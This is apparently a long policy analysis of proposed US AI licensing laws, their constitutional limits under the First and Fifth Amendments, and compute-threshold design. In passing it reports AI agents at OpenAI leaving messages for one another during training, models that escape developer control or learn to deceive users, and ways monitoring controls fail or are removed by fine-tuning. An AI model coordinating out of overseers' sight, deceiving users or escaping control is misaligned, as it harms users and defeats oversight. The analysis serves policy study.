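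The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill's wording also covers state rules that require developers to obtain "approval" as a condition of training or releasing a model. States would probably be unable to adopt their own frontier licences, even though the bill would not create a federal one.

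### Kill switches, a Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's two main provisions would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Companies would have to build the switch in advance, but the government could not order a shutdown as early as under the FRONTIER Act, which allows an order when a catastrophe is imminent. A switch would also be of little use for an open-weight model.

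Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The public knows their draft only through unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays that the bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

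The Senate draft's power to block a model would work like a licence if developers had to submit their models and wait for the government's judgement. If the government could act only when it happened to learn of a danger, Larch would launch in October as planned. The question was still unsettled. Klobuchar wants developers to test their models with government experts, which could lead to either result.

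Anthropic has been circulating its own bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Politico revealed the draft on 16 October. Independent evaluators would periodically review each developer and its frontier models, and would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk" they found to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. No other agency could suspend it.

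The harm thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act, at $1 billion or more than 50 people, but the list of dangers is shorter. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model and leaves the developer to argue afterwards, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government has persuaded a judge. If Anthropic's draft had been law in June, Commerce would have had to show a court that a weakness Anthropic considered minor threatened imminent mass harm, and Fable 5 would probably have stayed online. Anthropic had just lost its best products for 18 days, so it has an obvious interest in such a rule, though other developers would benefit too.

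Anthropic's proposals would cover some companies that the FRONTIER Act's audits would miss. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill applies to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A laboratory that spent heavily on research but sold nothing could therefore be covered. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

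### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Activity covered | Trigger | Who must prove what | Who decides | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing and deploying advanced AI | Threshold set by the new department; superintelligence banned outright | Developer must satisfy the department's rules | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Introduced 23 September 2026 |
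| ControlAI's plan | Training, large data centres, applications | 10^25 operations; 10^17 a second for data centres | Applicant must show how it will manage the risks | Independent commission | None specified | Campaign proposal |
| Hinton's proposal | Release | None specified | Developer must supply evidence of benefits and harms | International authority | None specified | Idea from an interview |
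| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use, deployment | 10^26 operations; imminent catastrophic risk for an order | Commerce must justify its order | Commerce Secretary, with later court review | For defying an order, $10 million a day and up to 10 years in prison | Introduced 23 July 2026; sent to committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operating AI systems | Certain catastrophic incidents | Company must have a working switch | Homeland Security Secretary | Not reported | Planned for the new Congress |
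| Senate draft | Release | Government judges the model unsafe | Not settled | Government, with court review | Not reported | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Release and use | Imminent risk from a short list | Commerce must convince a judge | Federal judge | Not reported | Private draft |

The proposals differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Larch would have to wait under the Sanders–Casar bill, ControlAI's plan and Hinton's proposal, but could go ahead under the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft.

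### After the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

The election result gave licensing more supporters. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, wants a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence at the top of her party's agenda "on day one". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, reportedly plans another bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until certain safeguards are in place. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's failed SB 1047, won a seat in the House. He wants independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them, an approach closer to the FRONTIER Act than to a licence.

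Any 2026 bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats will still need Republican support. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, can veto whatever passes, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

Given those numbers, the FRONTIER Act has better prospects than the Sanders–Casar bill. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and AI companies have a reason to want it because it would replace several state laws with one federal law. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, as part of a larger package. His party will be in the minority in the new Congress, but Trahan's will control the House.

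## Would a licence requirement survive a constitutional challenge in the United States?

An AI company could challenge a licensing law in court as soon as it took effect, and would probably argue that the law is a prior restraint, meaning a government bar on speech or publication before it occurs. Courts would probably uphold a licence requirement for large training runs but strike down a general requirement to get permission before publishing AI research. A licence requirement for releasing a model falls between these two cases, and no American court has decided how the Constitution applies to it.

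### Why courts distrust prior restraints

England required printers to get a licence until 1695, and the Americans who wrote the First Amendment wanted no such system. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court applied that principle to Jay Near's Minneapolis newspaper, which had accused local officials of protecting gangsters and regularly insulted Jews. A judge had shut it down under a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and the Court struck down the law five to four. Officials could still sue Near for libel, but the state could not stop his next issue. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as a ban on publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

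The state can punish Near after he publishes but can't stop him beforehand. Both discourage him from publishing, but in a prosecution the state has to prove its case, and the public can read the article and judge whether the prosecution is fair. If the state stops him beforehand, few people ever see what he wrote. Censors also tend to refuse too much, because people blame them for what they let through and rarely for what they hold back.

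In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a ban. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed one only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

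Stewart's test is much stricter than a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical AI developer, wants to publish weights that have a 5% chance of leading to $1 trillion of harm. Waiting a year to test the model could easily be worth the cost. But a 5% chance of harm doesn't meet Stewart's requirement that damage will "surely result", so a court that applied his test to the weights would let Larch publish.

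Some of the justices who ruled for the newspapers also stressed that Congress had never authorised the government to seek such a ban. Eight years later, the government sought another ban, this time under a statute that authorised it to do so.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Under the presidential order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, restricts all data about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material and its use in producing energy, unless the government has declassified the data. In the government's view, this covers even an idea that a private citizen works out from library books, which is why people call such information "born secret". The Act also lets the government ask a court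 to stop someone from revealing it.

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, used public sources and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing his article. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren barred publication in March. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which would deprive people of their lives and therefore of free speech as well.

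The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

United States v. Progressive (1979) is a weak precedent for AI controls, although supporters can cite it as a rare example of a judge stopping a publication because of a possible catastrophe. Judge Warren issued only a preliminary order, which binds no other court, and no higher court ruled on whether the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule is constitutional. The Act also dealt with one kind of weapon, whose effects were well known. No comparable statute covers AI research, and the dangers of that research are much less certain.

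### When is computer code speech?

AI companies would more likely rely on a series of cases about computer code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) traces them to Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student who developed an encryption method in the 1990s. Export rules treated encryption much like a weapon, so Bernstein had to ask the State Department for permission to share his work. It refused permission for both the program and the academic paper describing it.

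Bernstein sued and won. The trial court held that both the paper and the source code, the human-readable version of a program, were protected speech. It also suggested that the First Amendment protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein on narrower grounds. It protected his source code because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations, and it expressly left open whether object code is protected. It also objected that the export rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants inadequate access to the courts.

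The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein* no longer has any legal force, so it does not establish a constitutional right to publish code. The court withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government let Bernstein post his work before that panel could rule. Other courts still cite the opinion's reasoning.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. The Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it held that the government could still regulate what the code does, subject to intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny is much harder to pass, because the law must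 be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

A court can accept that software is partly speech and still uphold a restriction on it, as the Second Circuit did in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court upheld an order to take it down because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than any idea it expressed.

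The most important recent ruling concerns guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute code for 3D-printing firearms to anyone except licensed gun manufacturers, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article. Defense Distributed, which publishes such code, challenged the law. In February 2026 a unanimous Third Circuit panel ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause wrote for the panel that the First Amendment protects some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use", as quoted by Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights site. A company must therefore show that the restricted use of its code communicates ideas, as The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* explains.

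In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in which it upheld New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. If Larch went to court in the Third Circuit to challenge a licence requirement for publishing weights, it would have to explain what the file communicates to anyone.

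### Are model weights speech?

Rozenshtein thinks model weights are generally not speech. Bernstein's code explained his method to other cryptographers, but even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing by reading a model's billions of weights. People share weights so that computers can run them. Running a model may teach someone a lot about it, but Rozenshtein doesn't think that makes the weights speech. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though letting someone take it apart may be the best way to explain how it works.

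Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. Someone might publish weights to protest against AI regulation, which would be partly speech, though the government could probably still restrict it. A restriction on weights might also violate users' rights by keeping them from using the model, just as the government cannot ban a video game merely because it consists of object code. Rozenshtein answers that most people use AI over the internet and don't need the weights. This answer is weaker for people who can't send confidential data to a company's servers, or who want a model that no company can alter.

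Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He distinguishes the algorithms that run a language model from its weights, which are data derived from an enormous collection of human writing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that compiling other people's speech can be protected expression. Developers make similar editorial choices when they choose a model's training data. Paradis observes that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC.

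Paradis argues that weights can be protected even though nobody can read them directly, just as the music on a compact disc is protected though nobody can read the disc's pits. He concedes that a model abstracts from its sources far more than a disc does, but finds no case in which this difference mattered. Under his argument, restrictions on weights would face strict scrutiny, while algorithms would get less protection because they are mostly instructions. By contrast, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a version of his paper with Scher, expects courts to protect algorithms but not weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Mark's analysis, calls it a starting point because the subject lies outside its team's expertise.

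Paradis's argument would be strongest against a law that controlled what developers put into a model. A licence based on training compute would apply to Larch whether it trained on Fox News, MSNBC or recipes, so a court could accept that weights express something and still treat the licence as a rule about powerful machines. Paradis would reply that even a size limit burdens the compilation itself, as a limit on resolution would burden a photograph. But under *Corley*, the government could defend a limit aimed at what the machine does. The Third Circuit's ruling also makes it harder to claim that weights are speech at all.

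Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is a separate question. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib lists scholars who think it does but disagree about whose speech the answers are. Some suggest the programmers', others the users', and two say that nothing in existing law rules out rights for a sufficiently complex AI itself. Salib thinks the answers are nobody's speech. He, Rozenshtein and Doni Bloomfield point out in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle even if its user and everyone at OpenAI disagreed.

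An AI system's answers can deserve protection even if nobody is speaking, because people have a right to receive information. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies partly on this right. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send the Post Office a written request before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, not those of the foreign senders. Salib, Rozenshtein and Bloomfield accept that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional. They would apply intermediate scrutiny to safety rules, and think rules aimed at preventing mass casualties would pass.

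Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice for Congress, because a court that later decided weights are speech might otherwise strike down the whole scheme.

### Which activities would get the most protection?

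A licence to start a large training run restricts the use of computers, and Larch would have published nothing when it applied. Courts generally let governments regulate ordinary conduct even when the rules incidentally burden speech. A newspaper, for example, needs a building permit like any other business.

Larch's best precedent might be *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink. The tax applied only to the press, and because the state exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink each year, only a handful of large newspapers paid it. An AI licence would also apply to a few large companies. But the state had no good reason to tax ink instead of business in general. A legislature could explain that it singled out the training runs most likely to produce a dangerous model. The licence would be easier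 to defend if it covered every run above the threshold, including one for a model that predicts the weather.

**Internal use.** Larch has an even weaker First Amendment claim when its engineers use the unreleased model to write software or test security. Code that an agent runs to break into a server doesn't communicate anything to anyone. A licence could therefore require monitoring or a closed test environment without raising much of a First Amendment problem, but it would raise one if it dictated what the model could tell employees about politics.

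Once Larch sells access, millions of people may use the model to read and write, so the right to receive information matters much more. The government would be safest refusing a licence because of what the model can do, such as breaking into hospital networks. Refusing one because the model explains something dangerous, such as how to make a virus more contagious, looks more like censorship.

The government can sometimes win even when a law restricts speech because of its content. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even on settling disputes peacefully. Because the ban depended partly on what people said, the Court examined it more closely than it would a rule about conduct, but it gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security. A narrow rule against step-by-step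 help with biological weapons would have a reasonable chance of surviving, but tests like China's for "core socialist values" would be struck down.

**Publishing weights.** If courts follow Rozenshtein, the government could license publication as it licenses other dangerous products, but if they follow Paradis, the licence requirement would have to pass strict scrutiny. The government could argue that punishing a developer after publication can't recall the copies. Larch could argue that people can already download a similar model from China. The gap between open-weight and closed models would then be important evidence, because a judge would want to know what the licence achieved if an equivalent model was already available or would be within months.

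Everyone agrees that a paper about a training method is speech. Even Rozenshtein distinguishes model weights from academic research and readable source code. Mark would regard a born-secret rule for AI as a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unlawful. The government might win a case against a single paper that posed a specific, immediate danger, but a law covering all research on more efficient training would restrict thousands of harmless papers to catch a few dangerous ones.

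The government has narrower ways to keep research secret. It can classify work that it pays for or controls. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writing before publication. The government could therefore ask for similar promises from researchers who see its classified hacking tests. The Invention Secrecy Act also lets officials order a private inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security, but Larch could avoid such an order by not applying for a patent.

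### The safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*

The Constitution doesn't forbid every licence for speech. Maryland once required cinemas to submit each film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, deliberately showed one without doing so. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law lacked safeguards that any such system needs:

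1. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
2. A court must be able to rule quickly on any refusal.
3. The censor must go to court to stop the film and must prove there that the law allows a ban.

Suppose these rules applied to Larch's release in October. The authority could hold the model back for a few weeks while it decided. If it wanted to refuse a licence, it would have to sue and persuade a judge. If the evidence was inconclusive, the release could go ahead.

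The third *Freedman* safeguard would reverse the burden of proof in a precautionary licence. A licence with all the safeguards would work more like an emergency order that a judge has to approve. Anthropic's draft bill fits them well because it would make the Commerce Department convince a judge before halting a model. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic had none of these safeguards.

Courts relax the rules when officials don't judge what someone wants to say. In 1990 the Supreme Court considered a Dallas law that required licences for sex shops and adult cinemas. The lead opinion required a quick decision and quick access to the courts, but did not make the city sue, because the city was not judging individual films and a business that needed a licence to open had a strong incentive to go to court itself. In 2004 the Court held that ordinary court procedures were fast enough for a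 similar law in Littleton, Colorado, because that law had clear, objective criteria.

Permit systems that don't regulate content need fewer procedural safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit requirement for events with more than 50 people in city parks. It did not apply the *Freedman* rules, because the city was managing crowds rather than judging what people said. The city still needed standards clear enough for a judge to check its decisions.

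Most AI licences could probably qualify for the relaxed rules if their conditions were objective. A judge can easily check whether Larch ran specified tests or limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold its weights. But Congress could not safely copy the nuclear standard of "adequate protection" into a licence for publishing weights, because courts are much less willing to allow officials such broad discretion when a licence restricts speech.

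### Could the government act without a new law?

Congress could almost certainly create a licensing system under its power to regulate commerce, but a president who wanted one before Congress acted would need to find the authority in existing law. The main obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. *Constitutional Collision*, an analysis by the law firm MBHB, identifies it as a limit on how far federal agencies can extend their rules to AI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift power generation away from coal. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading.

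Several existing laws could support part of a licensing system.

| Law | What it allows | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Licences for sending sensitive technology to foreigners | It does not cover Americans who use a model at home |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrictions on dealings with foreign interests in a declared emergency | A domestic launch may involve no foreign interest |
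| Defense Production Act | Demands for information from industry, and priority for defence orders | It has no general power to forbid training or release |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Action against unfair or deceptive business practices | It has no system for approving products in advance |
| Atomic Energy Act | Control of nuclear secrets, whoever produces them | It could reach a model only because of nuclear information |

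The 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require reports on large training runs. Requiring permission for those runs would go much further, because a law that lets the president collect information about an activity does not also give the president power to forbid it. The Supreme Court has also read emergency economic powers narrowly, ruling in February 2026 that they do not let the president impose tariffs.

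The Atomic Energy Act may give the government more power over AI than it first appears to. If a model could explain secret details of a nuclear weapon, officials could argue that its weights contain born-secret information, even if the model had derived those details itself. No court has considered this argument, and it would not apply to a model whose only danger was its ability to hack.

### Notice, hearings and clear rules

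The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to use fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts decide how much procedure is enough by weighing what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly. In a real emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

A developer that already holds a licence has a strong claim to a hearing before the government revokes it. An applicant may not, because hoping for a licence doesn't create a right to one. An applicant such as Larch might spend billions of dollars on training and then learn that it cannot sell the model. Mark thinks the government should define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, so that companies know which decisions entitle them to a hearing.

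Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows what can go wrong without a hearing. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company should have had notice and a hearing first. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the Pentagon had assumed that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivering them. Anthropic had no such access, and Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes the judge as saying that the company could have "readily dispelled" the mistake.

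A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a separate designation under a different statute. The conservative news site RedState explains in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) that the government did not have to show a bad motive because this statute covered risks from "any person", while the one in Judge Lin's case referred to an "adversary".

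Neither court decided whether the government may license AI. Both cases concerned whom the government and its contractors buy from, and the government usually has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to stop a company from selling to everyone else. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Judge Lin left open whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are protected speech. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants test cases on whether creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

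Due process also requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to know what is forbidden. The Sanders–Casar bill might not meet this requirement, because its criminal ban depends on the meaning of "superintelligence". A developer could reasonably argue that it cannot tell before training a model whether the model will qualify. A numerical compute threshold would avoid this problem, even if it was a poor measure of danger.

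The licence application could also lead to lawsuits. The Institute for Law & AI warns that laws requiring AI companies to publish information can face First Amendment scrutiny because they compel speech. Musser adds in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) that forcing a company to reveal trade secrets to the public could count as taking its property without compensation. xAI has sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data.

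A licensing authority could avoid much of this trouble by keeping applications confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when the government used and disclosed data from its applications. The Supreme Court held that the company could claim compensation only for data it had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. Congress could therefore let an AI authority publish some of what developers submit, as long as the law made this clear before they applied.

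## Which activity should need a licence, and what threshold should trigger it?

Under the Constitution, Congress is probably fairly free to license chips, training and internal use, but less free to license publication. No stage does well on all three conditions a licence must meet to be useful: it must prevent some harm, officials must know enough by that stage to tell a good application from a bad one, and they must be able to catch people who did not apply.

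### From chips to published weights

When Larch, the hypothetical developer, rents its chips in January, officials can find out who it is, how many chips it wants and where they are, but they can't know anything about a model that doesn't exist yet. A permit for large clusters would be fairly easy to enforce, because so few companies make the chips, but officials would have little reason to refuse anyone except a smuggler or a front company. Weather forecasters and drug companies with large clusters would have to apply too. Registration would give officials the same list of who could train a frontier model, and nobody would have to wait for a permit.

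Training is the last stage at which refusing a licence keeps a dangerous model from being built. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a model is much harder to control once it has been trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, so officials who missed one large training run might have to monitor many small clusters. Deleting the model might not solve the problem, because even if Larch destroyed every copy, it might be unable to prove this to a rival government.

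But nobody knows much about the model in March. Under the plan in *Certified Safe*, a developer would need authorisation to train, and would submit the model's details, a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities as training progresses, and proof of the developer's security measures. Officials can check the security measures at that point, but the forecast may be wrong because models sometimes gain abilities in unpredictable jumps. An authority could therefore refuse a company with poor security, but it could rarely justify refusing a careful company because of what its model might turn out to do. It could instead require Larch to test copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints) and to stop if one did far better than expected.

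By July the weights exist, and officials can test the model as well as inspect the building. Larch's training licence could already set conditions on how Larch guards the weights. A separate licence for possession matters when the weights move, for example to a cloud company that runs the model for Larch, or to whoever buys Larch's assets if it goes bankrupt. These holders didn't train the model, so a training licence would not bind them. The requirement could cover only unpublished weights, because the police can't find every copy of a model that anyone could download.

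A licence that began with internal use in August would start too late to prevent problems like OpenAI's, because OpenAI's agents left their first messages for one another during a training run. A model in reinforcement learning already carries out tasks, often with software tools, so the same safeguards have to cover both training and internal use.

Licensing is difficult to enforce for use inside the company because outsiders can't see it. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved internal use among the main challenges for its scheme. A model's risk also depends on what other models the company has. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. An official who approved the two separately could miss the danger of letting them work together. A standing licence for the company, with monitoring records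 that inspectors can read, suits internal use better than permission for each model or each use.

Officials know the most in October, when the tests are finished, and they can easily enforce the rule because Larch cannot sell a product in secret. However, according to an argument in Fortune (2026), nobody can certify a general-purpose system in advance, because certifiers would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. The proposed alternative is continuous evaluation in real use. This is a good reason not to treat the October approval as final, but a weak objection to requiring approval before Larch publishes the weights, because Larch could not withdraw them if a later evaluation found a problem.

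Much of the technology for supervising access exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what a model does while people use it, and found that major providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen of them. That technology may not work well enough for a regulator. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, can remove controls built into the model.

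### Would rules on use be enough?

Some people would license none of these activities and regulate only what people do with AI. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, makes this case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and has no special regime for making hammers. The firm argues that rules on how engineers build models burden small companies and don't change whether a fraudster is liable.

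The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), argues that the maker of a general-purpose model can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, just as the maker of a web browser or a calculator can't. He expects that if the law holds makers liable anyway, only big companies with large legal teams will make such models. He would regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

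The hammer comparison assumes that a model is about as dangerous as a hammer. Governments regulate who may make and hold explosives and plutonium, because punishing the bomber afterwards comes too late. Rules for customers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the models responsible were still inside OpenAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users generally won't be able to tell and may be among its victims.

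Legislators would also have to predict how a system would be used. Jérémie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he described regulating the more extreme risks one use at a time as a "losing game of whac-a-mole".

Rules on use can also burden far more people. The bill HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered in 2025, would have required businesses to write impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans or health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a company might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so licensing those would not affect most businesses.

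Howard's list is still a good guide to where rules on use work best, because a hospital knows far more than Larch about how its doctors will use a model. A government can regulate both models and their uses, as the European Union does, just as aviation regulators certify both engines and aircraft. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a frontier model to a jet engine that manufacturers could put into many aircraft, and an AI system for a risky use to a supersonic aircraft.

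### Counting training compute

Most thresholds for frontier models use training compute, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The usual formula is

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs two operations per parameter: it multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. In many large models, each token uses only some of the parameters, so the formula counts only those, which are called active parameters.

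Suppose Larch's model has 500 billion active parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives

*6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP*

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 floating-point operations would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but just below California's 10^26. The EU would therefore presume that the model poses a systemic risk, while a rule using California's threshold would not cover it.

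PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a smaller example from the European Commission's guidelines. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the formula. For another model, the guidelines calculate 6.5 × 10^23 operations from 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the second figure implies the chips ran at about half their top speed. An inspector could calculate Larch's compute both ways, and a large difference would suggest that Larch had left something out of its report.

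### How a fixed line decays

A statute can fix the number of operations, but better methods and better data keep reducing the number a given capability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years

*compute needed = compute needed today ÷ r^t*

If the number of operations needed to match Larch's model falls threefold a year, a developer would need 9 × 10^25 ÷ 9, or 10^25, after two years, which equals the EU's threshold. If it falls sixfold a year, the developer would need 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the EU's threshold.

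Researchers disagree about the rate. The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining, the main stage of training, had halved about every eight months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) got a similar rate from the length of tasks that models can complete, a measure that also reflects later training. The sixfold figure is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests. Its estimate for only the developers with the best methods is about ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

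Two of the newer estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of around tenfold for all training, with an 80% chance that the rate lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the most efficient models to reach each level of capability from 2023 to 2025. At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out any gains from better data.

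| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 9 × 10^25 capability needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4.7 years |
| Epoch AI, pretraining only | About 3-fold | 2 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 21 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10-fold | 11 months |
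| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 6 to 10 months |

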